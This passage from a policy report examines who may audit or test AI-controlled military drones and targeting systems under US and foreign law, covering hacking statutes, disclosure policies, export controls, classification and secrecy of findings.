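The drone might not qualify as a "major" system anyway, because the definition requires at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Counting users makes sense for an office chatbot but is a strange way to measure a weapon's importance. Four hundred operators could launch thousands of drones, and the fewer people a drone needs, the less likely it is to meet the threshold. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems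 may have few users.

Two other sections give Congress more information. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An earlier law already requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver could still last longer than planned without a new notice.

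Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI, including policies for evaluating it. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that it existed.

None of these sections gives an outsider a right to test anything. Industry and academia may advise on the security standards, but Pentagon staff control the assessments and Congress receives the notices. For example, a university researcher could help write the rule that a drone must reject unsigned updates, but would have no right to check whether a drone does so.

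### The 2027 bill

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would write the Directive 3000.09 review into law, so the Secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a policy. The draft also sets criteria for testing autonomous weapons, which would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include fail-safe mechanisms, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. If a drone attacked a bus, those records might help an auditor determine whether the vision model had misidentified the bus or someone had changed the list of target categories.

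The committee's text assigns the testing to the operational test office, which would have to ensure that the weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That wording fits a security audit well, but the office would do this work with far fewer people than it had in early 2025. The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

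The Senate text doesn't directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant one. If so, writing the review into law would do little to restrain the Pentagon, because officials could waive the review whenever they wanted to move quickly.

The looser House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee also contained one programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another for deploying AI models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues describe this reporting as internal to the Pentagon. Neither they nor the Arms Control Association mentions any right for outsiders to inspect a weapon.

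The full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December 2026, and the bill was not yet law. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes the differences as unresolved, whereas Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls the House text final.

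That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), addresses some of the complaints about the test office. Section 212 covers the office's deputy directors, whose senior posts the 2025 reorganisation abolished, and the availability of its annual reports. Section 217 covers a repository for test data. GAO had suggested the Pentagon might need its own after the office lost access to a contractor's repository for about two months. Section 219 covers the "cyber hardening" of weapons. The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

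### Reviews in other countries

Most countries have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

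An Article 36 review determines whether a weapon is lawful, which can depend on whether it is secure. International law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Suppose a drone normally tells military trucks from buses, but a cheap printed pattern makes it confuse them. A lawyer who knew about the pattern might approve the drone only for areas without civilians, or ask for a repair first. The lawyer would need adversarial test results to decide, so a government that took Article 36 seriously would have a reason to order such tests.

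No outsider can force a government to review a weapon under Article 36. Each government reviews its own weapons, decides what counts as "new" and need not publish the result. Only a minority of countries are known to do so systematically. If Russia reviewed its V2U drone and found it lawful, Article 36 would give Ukraine no right to see the reasoning or test one of the drones, though Ukraine can test those it shoots down.

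Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to a mandate for outside auditors. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, demand access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. But Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The Commission could therefore send experts to examine a commercial language model, but could not use the Act to audit a weapon that contains it. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

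Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a policy for making military AI dependable, in November 2024. It requires project teams to assess risks, test their systems and name the people responsible. Like Directive 3000.09, it binds the ministry's own staff and gives outsiders no right to check the work. Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office, has a legal right to the ministry's documents, similar to GAO's.

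NATO allies set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022. Its members come from the allied governments. The board advises on responsible AI and has worked on a certification standard. An ally could use that standard to judge its own drone, but the board cannot order the ally to hand the drone over.

### What a private auditor can demand

None of these American, British, EU or NATO rules gives a private auditor a right to inspect a weapon, though a few American arrangements come close. Some other country's law may grant that right.

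The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many contractors to pass a security inspection before they can win certain contracts. Accredited private firms carry out a large share of these inspections, and the contractor picks and pays the firm. The inspectors check whether the contractor's own networks protect sensitive information, but they don't attack the weapon. Section 1513 of the 2026 act directs the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, so private inspection of AI contractors is a realistic possibility. Such an inspection could cover the server where a company trains the drone's model, but the Pentagon would have to write the rules to include the drone as well.

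The Institute for Defense Analyses, a private non-profit organisation, has had much deeper access. It managed the Pentagon's raw test data and analysed it for the operational test office. But that access came from a contract, and the institute had no right of its own to insist on continuing when Hegseth's order of May 2025 ended its staff support for the office.

In a lawsuit, a court can sometimes order a company to let the other side's experts examine a product. Someone injured by a drone could sue the manufacturer and ask for such an inspection, though it would come too late to prevent that injury. The US government could respond by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a case when disclosure would endanger national security. A judge might then exclude the evidence or dismiss the case.

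Congress could create the missing right to demand an audit. It often orders the Pentagon to commission a study from an outside body such as the National Academies, and it could order a security audit in the same way. The law would have to specify the kind of auditor, require manufacturers to provide the code and model weights, and fund the audit separately from the Secretary's budget. It would also have to define the weapons by what their AI does, since a threshold based on cost or number of users would leave out many of the drones.

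## When outside hackers may lawfully test a weapon

A private auditor has no right to inspect an American weapon but might get permission to test one. Permission here means the owner's consent or a legal protection, either of which keeps prosecutors and companies from taking legal action against the tester but doesn't oblige anyone to provide access. Without permission, a hacker who breaks into a weapon's computer usually commits a crime, even if they report the flaw the same day.

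### Unauthorised access

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Several offences in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015) could apply to someone who tests a weapon:

- accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information from a US department or agency
- accessing a nonpublic government computer without authorisation, even if the hacker takes nothing
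- obtaining classified defence information this way, then passing it on or keeping it, with reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help another country

None of these offences depends on whether the hacker meant to help. A researcher who guesses the password of an army's update server, looks around briefly and then tells the army has still committed the second offence. The owner can also sue if the break-in causes at least $5,000 in losses in a year, including the cost of investigating it.

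The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse the parts they may enter. The ruling helps a soldier who has a login for a drone's planning laptop and explores it, but not an outsider who has no login.

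### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* sets three conditions for such research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them.

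The last condition fits weapons badly. Suppose a researcher breaks into a drone's computer, works out a printed pattern that makes the drone miss, and publishes it to protect civilians. The pattern makes the people under the drone safer, but not the drone or the soldiers who fly it. A prosecutor could reasonably decide that the policy didn't apply. A researcher who reported the pattern privately to the army would have a much better case that it did.

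Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going against its advice. These requirements make careless prosecutions harder. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state prosecutor, a manufacturer or a foreign government can ignore it. Defendants cannot rely on it in court either, according to Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022). The department can also replace the policy at any time, as it did with the 2014 version.

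### The copyright exemption

A manufacturer may have encrypted the weapon's software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, which have included one for good-faith security research since 2015. The current version, from October 2024, lets researchers bypass the lock on a device they acquired lawfully, or on someone else's computer if its owner or operator authorises it.

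The exemption removes liability only for bypassing a digital lock. It is no defence to a hacking charge, and it doesn't allow researchers to distribute their bypassing tools.

### The Pentagon's disclosure policy

Since 2016, the Pentagon has invited anyone to report flaws in its public websites, though it does not pay for reports. Its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) receives them. In January 2021, the Pentagon extended the scheme to all its publicly accessible information systems, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

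The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2016) allows researchers to test only remotely, and only as much as they need to prove that a flaw exists. They may not copy data out, overload a system, trick staff or do any physical testing, and they need written permission to publish. In return, the Pentagon promises not to start or recommend a prosecution or lawsuit against researchers who follow the rules. If somebody else takes legal action, the Pentagon will tell them that, as far as it knows, the researcher complied.

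DC3 calls this a "legal safe harbor". However, the policy expressly grants no authorisation to access Pentagon systems, and the hacking law depends on authorisation. On a literal reading, a researcher could follow every rule in the policy and still commit an offence. Prosecution seems unlikely, but the Pentagon could have removed the doubt, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does for that department's public systems. If a third party takes legal action against a researcher who complied with that policy, the department will confirm that it authorised the research.

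Weapons are mostly outside the Pentagon's vulnerability disclosure policy. A drone in a depot isn't publicly accessible, and taking it apart would be physical testing, which the policy bans. It is less clear whether the policy covers the drone's radio link. The 2021 expansion included "frequency-based communication" and industrial control systems, according to ITPro's *Defense Dept. expands vulnerability disclosure program to all publicly accessible defense systems*. Anyone nearby can receive a drone's signal, so a researcher might argue that the link is publicly accessible. The Pentagon's definition of "publicly accessible" doesn't settle the question, because it depends on whether the researcher kept to the policy's limits rather than on the type of system. Even if the policy covers the link, jamming it would break the rule against denial of service.

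The U.S. Department of Defense has to manage flaws in a drone's computer, but it hasn't asked the public to look for them. *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020) requires the department's staff to manage flaws in all software and hardware on its information network. Department rules count "platform information technology", which includes computers built into weapons, as part of that network.

The update server may belong to a contractor, and the Pentagon's promise doesn't stop a contractor from suing. DC3 runs a separate scheme for contractors, but they join voluntarily. During the scheme's pilot, researchers could test only publicly accessible systems, according to DC3's *DIB-VDP Pilot FAQ*.

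Researchers who report a flaw also lose some control over it. The Pentagon promises to use reports only for defence. But under its 2020 instruction, DC3 must put reported flaws forward for consideration in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In that process, US agencies decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for a while for intelligence or military use. These commitments are hard to reconcile. If a researcher reported a flaw in a commercial part used in both American and Russian drones, some officials would want to keep it secret.

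### What a contract adds

A contract can authorise testing that the disclosure policy does not. For the example drone, the written scope would list the airframes by serial number, the model version, the planning laptop and the update server. Whoever controls each item has to consent. In 2019, an Iowa sheriff arrested two professional testers who were breaking into a county courthouse under a contract with the state's judicial branch. They spent a night in jail because the state and the county disagreed about who could permit the test. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

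The rules of engagement set out how the testers may attack. For a drone, they would cover the hours of flying, the radio frequencies and the removal of the warhead. Stop conditions require the testers to halt if, for instance, a person walks onto the range, an attack spreads to a live military network, or the testers find that a real enemy has already broken in.

In the Pentagon's bug bounties, the system's owner and an outside company agree in advance on the scope and the price, usually $250,000 to $800,000, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hack the Pentagon For DoD Partners* (2022). The company screens the hackers' backgrounds, and detailed logs record what they do. The guide recommends attacking the working system instead of a test copy, because the Pentagon has always found differences between the two. The hacking lasts four weeks, so a contract for a drone should say whether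 its makers may retrain the model during that time.

The guide also describes a good candidate as a programme whose leaders don't fear that a test will show their superiors how vulnerable the product is. That criterion makes sense for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves out the programmes that most need testing.

Liability is harder to settle for a weapon than for a website, because a drone that testers are hacking can crash into someone. The owner can promise not to sue the testers, but other people could still sue them. US agencies generally can't promise to cover all of those claims, because they may not commit money that Congress hasn't provided. The testers would therefore need insurance.

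The contract should also settle who owns the findings. If the army owns them and can forbid publication, the testers may find a serious flaw that no one else outside the army ever hears about. An independent auditor would want at least the right to send the full report to a named outside body with the necessary clearances, such as a committee of Congress.

### When sharing a finding is an export

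Even with the owner's consent, testers can't show the weapon's data to anyone they like. The US arms export rules, known as ITAR, cover hardware and "technical data", which is roughly the information needed to design, build, operate, repair, test or modify a weapon. Sending this data abroad counts as an export, and so does revealing it to a foreign person inside the United States, whether in conversation, on a screen or by letting them inspect the weapon. Citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign persons. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

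If an American security firm shows the drone's circuit diagrams to a German specialist in its Boston office, that counts as exporting them to Germany, even though they never left Boston. The Pentagon's bounty guide allows researchers from NATO countries, Australia and New Zealand to take part. That works well for testing a website, but testing a weapon would also require an export licence or an exemption.

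Audit findings are harder to classify under ITAR than diagrams. A foreigner would learn little about how to build or operate a drone from the bare statement that it has a weak password. A full report with source code extracts and instructions for fixing the flaw probably counts as technical data. A pattern that testers computed from the weapon's model weights falls somewhere in between. The State Department, which administers ITAR, can rule on such questions, and a cautious auditor would ask before emailing findings to a colleague abroad.

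Published information is generally exempt from export controls, as is basic research at American universities that the researchers are free to publish. These exemptions cover most academic papers about fooling vision models. But a university team that signs a test contract giving the Pentagon a veto over publication can lose the research exemption, which can keep the team's foreign students out of the project.

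### Britain, Belgium and China

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans unauthorised access whatever the motive. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis promised researchers a statutory defence that they could use in court, which they can't do with the American policy. Details emerged in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without checking that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce. Researchers would also have to do the tests in person, and the proposals didn't address whether they could use AI agents.

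The government promised the defence again on 9 December 2026 in its National Cyber Action Plan, but did not specify who would qualify (Martin, *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*). It had not yet published the bill that would create the defence (KBY Technologies, *National Cyber Action Plan*, 2026). Under the May version of the defence, an accredited tester could scan the drone's update server from outside, but trying the default password would still be a crime.

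Since February 2023, a safe harbour in Belgian law has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's consent, provided that they have no intent to harm or defraud and do no more than necessary. They must promptly report the flaw to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and may not publish it without the authority's agreement. This protection probably wouldn't help much with weapons, because the European directive behind the current version of the law leaves out defence bodies. A hacker would be unwise to test a Belgian army system without a written agreement. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending changes to German criminal law.

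China regulates what happens after someone finds a security flaw. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the company has a fix, and may not share an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker.

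This matters to auditors elsewhere because many drones contain Chinese parts. If testers of a Ukrainian drone found a flaw in its Chinese radio module, they would normally tell the module's manufacturer so it could be fixed. The manufacturer might then have to tell the Chinese state within two days, probably well before Ukraine had repaired its drones. The army that owned the drone might reasonably ask the testers to wait before telling the manufacturer.

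### Taking apart a second-hand drone

Some military hardware reaches the second-hand market. In 2022, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought US military biometric scanners on eBay. One scanner held the names, fingerprints and iris scans of more than 2,600 people.

If an American researcher buys a used military drone from someone who had the right to sell it, taking it apart at home is mostly lawful. The researcher owns the computer inside and needs nobody else's authorisation to open it. The copyright exemption allows the researcher to get past the encryption.

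The seller may not have had that right. Armed forces usually disable weapons before disposing of them, so an intact one may be stolen. A Russian drone found in a Ukrainian field raises a similar problem, because captured weapons generally belong to the state whose forces captured them. Bringing one into the United States also requires an import permit. Sale and disposal papers would settle most of these questions.

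The researcher's rights also cover only the drone itself. If its memory contains a password for the army's update server, logging in without the server owner's written consent is unauthorised access. Publishing design details could be an unlicensed export, and a State Department ruling would settle whether it is. Secrecy laws would also apply to any classified files on board.

### A targeting system exposed online

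Suppose a hacker in the United States finds the login page of a system like Maven through a search engine for internet-connected devices. Looking at a page that any visitor can see is generally lawful, and so is reporting it to DC3.

It is doubtful whether the hacker may try the default password. The Pentagon's policy allows the minimum testing needed to prove a flaw, and one login might qualify. But a system connected to the internet by mistake may not count as "publicly accessible", and it may belong to a contractor that has not promised to allow such testing. After logging in, the hacker would clearly break the rules by moving one of the yellow boxes or downloading the target list. Keeping a screenshot of classified targets as proof could be a much more serious offence than the login.

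The hacker can settle the matter by stopping at the login page and asking the programme's lead at DC3. Under the policy, researchers with questions should do nothing further until they have had that discussion. Written consent from the system's owner would be even better.

### Attacking the open-weight model inside a weapon

The V2U's vision model is reportedly a trained copy of YOLOv5, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A researcher can download the original, run it at home and look for patterns that fool it without accessing anyone else's computer. YOLOv5's licence permits this. Some other models have licences that restrict their use, but breaking those terms would normally lead to a licensing dispute rather than a hacking charge.

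Publishing the results is usually lawful too, since scientists routinely publish attacks on public vision models. It is doubtful whether an American researcher may lawfully help a foreign army use a pattern against a particular weapon. ITAR also covers "defense services", meaning certain kinds of help to foreigners with military equipment, and these can require a licence even if all the information is public. The State Department could settle whether the researcher's help would need one.

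It could not show whether the pattern also fools the V2U's retrained copy of the model. To find out, the researcher would need a captured V2U or help from someone who has one.

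## What secrecy does to an audit and its findings

An owner that lets auditors test a weapon can still stop them from telling anyone what they found. Most of that power comes from classification, by which a government legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Classification affects who can join an audit, where auditors work and who can read the report. DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks the AI on military vehicles, is a useful example because DARPA published its security requirements.

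### Choosing the testers

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could harm national security. SABER is a Secret programme. DARPA told bidders that everyone who takes part in its trials needs at least a Secret clearance, and the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. A permanent resident could do some of the unclassified research between trials, but could not see classified information or "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified material that agencies still restrict.

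These rules exclude many people who know how to attack AI models, because a large share of AI researchers at American universities are foreign nationals. The rules also make it hard to use a crowd of hackers. When a bidder proposed a scattered team with only some members holding clearances, DARPA answered that on-site testing would make this difficult.

Companies need clearances too. DARPA's call for proposals required a lead company that could already store Secret material and had at least three senior managers who were US citizens with Secret clearances. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a clearance. A small AI security firm with no defence customers would therefore need to find a sponsor before it could bid. Even the guide to which facts about SABER are secret was a controlled document, and bidders had 19 days to request it.

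Even with the right clearance, a tester can see classified information only if the officials who control it decide that the tester needs it. If those officials work for the office that manages the drone, they could refuse to release the training records that would show whether the office had overlooked poisoned data.

### Secure rooms and compartments

Testers must do Secret work in approved places and on approved computers. SABER's contractors had to show that they could get a Secret computer system with enough computing power for the work within 90 days of the award. One bidder said that approval of a new secure room could take more than six months. SABER's first two trials fall in months 5 and 7, so a team that had to wait that long could miss both. Approved computers usually have no internet connection, so testers cannot use most commercial AI models on them unless the government has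 installed a copy.

The Office of Senator Warren says the 2025 reorganisation of the operational test office also restricted the government's own testers' access to secure rooms, and quotes GAO's finding that this made classified oversight harder.

Some weapons belong to special access programmes, which exclude anyone not on an approved list, whatever their clearance. Such a programme can divide a weapon into compartments. Suppose one compartment covers a drone's camera, another the imagery that trained its model and a third its update link. A tester admitted only to the third might break into the link without learning whether an altered image sent through it would corrupt the model. The audit could then miss the most damaging attack, even though at least one tester had access to each compartment.

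SABER has a similar limit. DARPA ruled out techniques classified above Secret, so if US intelligence agencies have better attacks at a higher classification, the trials won't include them. A rival's intelligence agency may have developed the same attacks.

### When the finding is secret

Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. Most of a weapon's serious flaws qualify, because an enemy could use knowledge of them to defeat it. For example, the fact that a drone's vision model sometimes misses trucks might stay unclassified, but the printed pattern that makes it miss them, along with the heights and angles at which the pattern works, would probably be classified.

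Secrecy can keep a finding from the people who need it. If a subcontractor's engineers wrote the update software but have no clearances, they can't read how the testers broke in. The army could tell them to make the software reject unsigned updates, but without details of the attack they would find it harder to reproduce it and check their repair. An allied army that bought the same drone might not hear about the flaw at all, since US agencies can mark reports as closed to foreigners.

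The order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. That rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't read a classified finding to judge whether it should be secret. A default password on a weapon is also embarrassing as well as useful to an enemy, so an official could have both a legitimate and an improper reason to classify it.

### What testers may publish

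Security clearances add restrictions beyond DARPA's right to approve SABER publications. Anyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement with no end date, and some agreements require the signer to submit later writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had skipped the review he had agreed to. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

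Under the Espionage Act, wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it is punishable by up to ten years in prison. An auditor who sent a full report to a newspaper because the army had ignored it for two years would risk prosecution, and American courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. The lawful course would be to take the report to an inspector general or to a committee of Congress cleared to receive it.

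Classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a researcher working at home finds a way to fool YOLOv5 using its public weights, that finding is not a government secret. An auditor with full access to a weapon may therefore be able to say less in public than a researcher with no access.

### The case for secrecy

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker 90 days before they publish. Weapons take longer to fix, because the military may have to test the new software, recall the hardware and update units in the field. If that took 18 months, publication after 90 days would leave the fleet exposed to a publicly known flaw for about 15 months.

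But secrecy doesn't speed up repairs, and it can remove the pressure to make them. The weapons programme that left 19 of its 20 known flaws unfixed did so in secret, so no newspaper or voter could ask about them. The delay also varies between parts of the same weapon. An army that retrains its drone's model every week might fix a flaw in the model long before it replaces a faulty radio.

Defenders of secrecy also argue that an enemy can exploit a published flaw immediately. That is true of a password or a printed pattern, and even a general warning about the update link would tell an enemy where to look. Opponents usually reply that the enemy may already know about the flaw. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders independently discover about 5.7% of secret software flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using different data from the same period, estimated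 15% to 20%.

At RAND's rate, the lower of the two, any single flaw would probably stay secret for years. But if a weapon has 19 secret flaws and the discoveries are independent, the chance that an outsider finds at least one within a year is about 67% at RAND's rate and 95% at a rate of 15%. Both rates come from civilian software. Weapons are harder to obtain, which should lower the rate, except for drones that land in enemy territory. AI models have also become much better at finding flaws since 2017, which may raise it.

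Much of the benefit of disclosing a weapon's flaws goes to the country that discloses them, whether or not its rivals do the same. Its legislators can refuse to pay for a bad weapon, and its soldiers can learn not to rely on one. This weakens the remaining argument for secrecy, which is that Russia publishes no list of the V2U's flaws, so an American list would give Russia something for nothing.

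There is a strong case for hiding the details of an attack until the repair reaches the troops, but a much weaker one for hiding how many serious flaws a weapon has and how long they have gone unrepaired.

### Flaws in parts that both sides use

A government has another reason to keep a flaw secret when its rival's weapon shares it. For example, American testers auditing an American drone might find a previously unknown flaw in its computer, the Jetson Orin, which the V2U also uses.

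The US government would normally decide what to do about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from 2017. The agency that finds the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency, which notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest have five business days to accept the proposed decision or object to it. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes.

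The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw or it becomes public some other way.

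In the example, telling Nvidia would lead to a repair for the American drone and for many civilian robots. But the repair could also reach Russia, and the United States might lose a way to disable V2Us. Staying silent would preserve that option but leave the American drone exposed. The army could try to repair only its own drones, but if Russia recovered one, Russian engineers could compare its software with the public version and find what had changed. Officials would be most tempted to stay silent if Russia relied on the Jetson far more than the United States did.

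The process doesn't cover devices that are merely misconfigured, so a default password would fall outside it. Agreements with companies or foreign partners can also restrict what the government discloses. The charter was written for ordinary software and hardware, and it is unclear whether it covers a pattern that fools a vision model.

### The missing test reports

For years, the operational test office's annual reports were one of the few regular public sources on flaws in American weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Pentagon stopped posting them online for some years after 2001, although anyone could get a printed copy.

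The Pentagon restricted the 2021 report differently, by moving details into a controlled version. The public version left out information about 22 major programmes, according to *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E’s Annual Weapons Testing Report*, a protest organised by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The office's acting head, Raymond O'Toole, said the armed services were ultimately responsible for deciding which information was controlled, Breaking Defense reported. The services that owned the weapons could therefore influence which flaws the public read about.

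Congress responded in 2022 by changing the law, according to the amendment notes on the legal site CounselStack. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the Director must also give Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on who may read it.

On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The office's Director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to military personnel, government staff and some contractors after a background check.

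The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The concern is reasonable in principle. An AI model could read all 25 years and list the problems each weapon still had, and under existing classification rules a collection of harmless facts can be sensitive.

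But the removal came far too late to protect the old reports, because any foreign intelligence service could have copied them years earlier. On 17 August, anyone who knew or could find the files' old addresses could still open them, and POGO has since published copies. The argument for secrecy is stronger for future reports. A Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public would be able to read them.

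POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires an unrestricted version of the annual report, and the other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website any report it must by law send to Congress. The Pentagon could argue that it obeys the first by sending Congress an unrestricted copy, but that would not satisfy the second.

In their August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also asked what analysis the removal was based on and when the reports would return. They set a deadline of 26 August. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published five days after the deadline, mentions no reply, and no reply or restoration appears to be public.

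Congress may require the reports to be made available. Section 212 of the U.S. House's December text of the 2027 defence bill covers their availability. The section's title in the June version, as listed by Bill Sponsor, did not mention the reports, so lawmakers probably added the provision in response to the removal.

According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter in July 2026, saying the report contained controlled unclassified information. GAO could still examine the aircraft's records, but the public could not read its conclusions.

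### Ways to disclose part of a finding

An auditor can publish some findings and withhold others. GAO's 2018 review publicly described the general pattern of flaws without naming any weapons. Aggregate findings like these show whether a problem is common and give an enemy little help, but a legislator can't use them to ask why a particular drone is still in service.

Totals can also mislead when the denominator is missing. The US government reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2023, including 10 that it had held back in earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret. The 39 would be about 91% of the combined total if it kept 4 secret, but only about 9% if it kept 400.

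With delayed disclosure, the public eventually gets the full finding. The main choice is whether the delay ends with a repair or on a fixed date. If publication must wait for a repair, an owner can keep a flaw secret forever by never repairing it. A fixed date avoids that but may endanger soldiers who are still using the weapon. An audit contract could combine the two by requiring publication of the details once the flaw is repaired, and disclosure that a serious flaw exists if it is still unrepaired after, say, two years. A long delay also makes a finding less useful if the model is frequently retrained.

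Classified reports can give legislators the full details immediately, and legislators can cut a weapon's funding. But they can't easily explain the cut to voters, and few have staff who can judge a technical finding. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the Secretary of Defense can withhold some details of special access programmes from the regular reports, but must give them to the chair and senior opposition member of each defence committee. Since there are two armed services committees and two appropriations committees, as few as eight people could receive those details.

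A panel of outsiders with security clearances can supply the missing expertise. Its members read the secret evidence and publish as much of their judgement as the government allows. The public has to trust them on the rest, so it matters who chose them. JASON, a group of independent scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, already does classified studies. The December text of the 2027 defence bill would modify JASON's advisory role.

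### The 1990 panel on nuclear weapon safety

The best precedent for such a panel concerned accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to assess the safety of the American stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford, a long-standing government adviser, chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and later led the Pentagon's research, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

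The panel ran no tests of its own. Its members had the clearances to read secret studies and question the weapons laboratories, the armed forces and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They were independent of the people then running the weapons programme, and they answered to Congress. But they had ties to the field, and Foster had led one of the organisations whose work they were judging. An equally well-informed panel on AI-controlled weapons would probably have similar ties.

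In an unclassified report published in December 1990, the panel concluded that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than officials had believed. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate accidents in three dimensions, which revealed dangers that earlier calculations had missed. Only about half of the weapons had modern electrical safeguards against accidental detonation. About a quarter used insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

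The report named the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile as one of the weapons that worried the panel most. The warheads sit around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate, and they contain ordinary high explosive. A handling accident could set off the propellant and then the warheads' explosive, scattering plutonium or possibly causing a nuclear explosion. The Navy had accepted this design partly to save weight and preserve the missile's range.

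The panel also criticised the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert, because a fire on the aircraft could threaten its warhead. The panel recommended modern electrical safeguards for every nuclear weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant plutonium cores for those carried on aircraft. It called for an urgent review of the Trident design.

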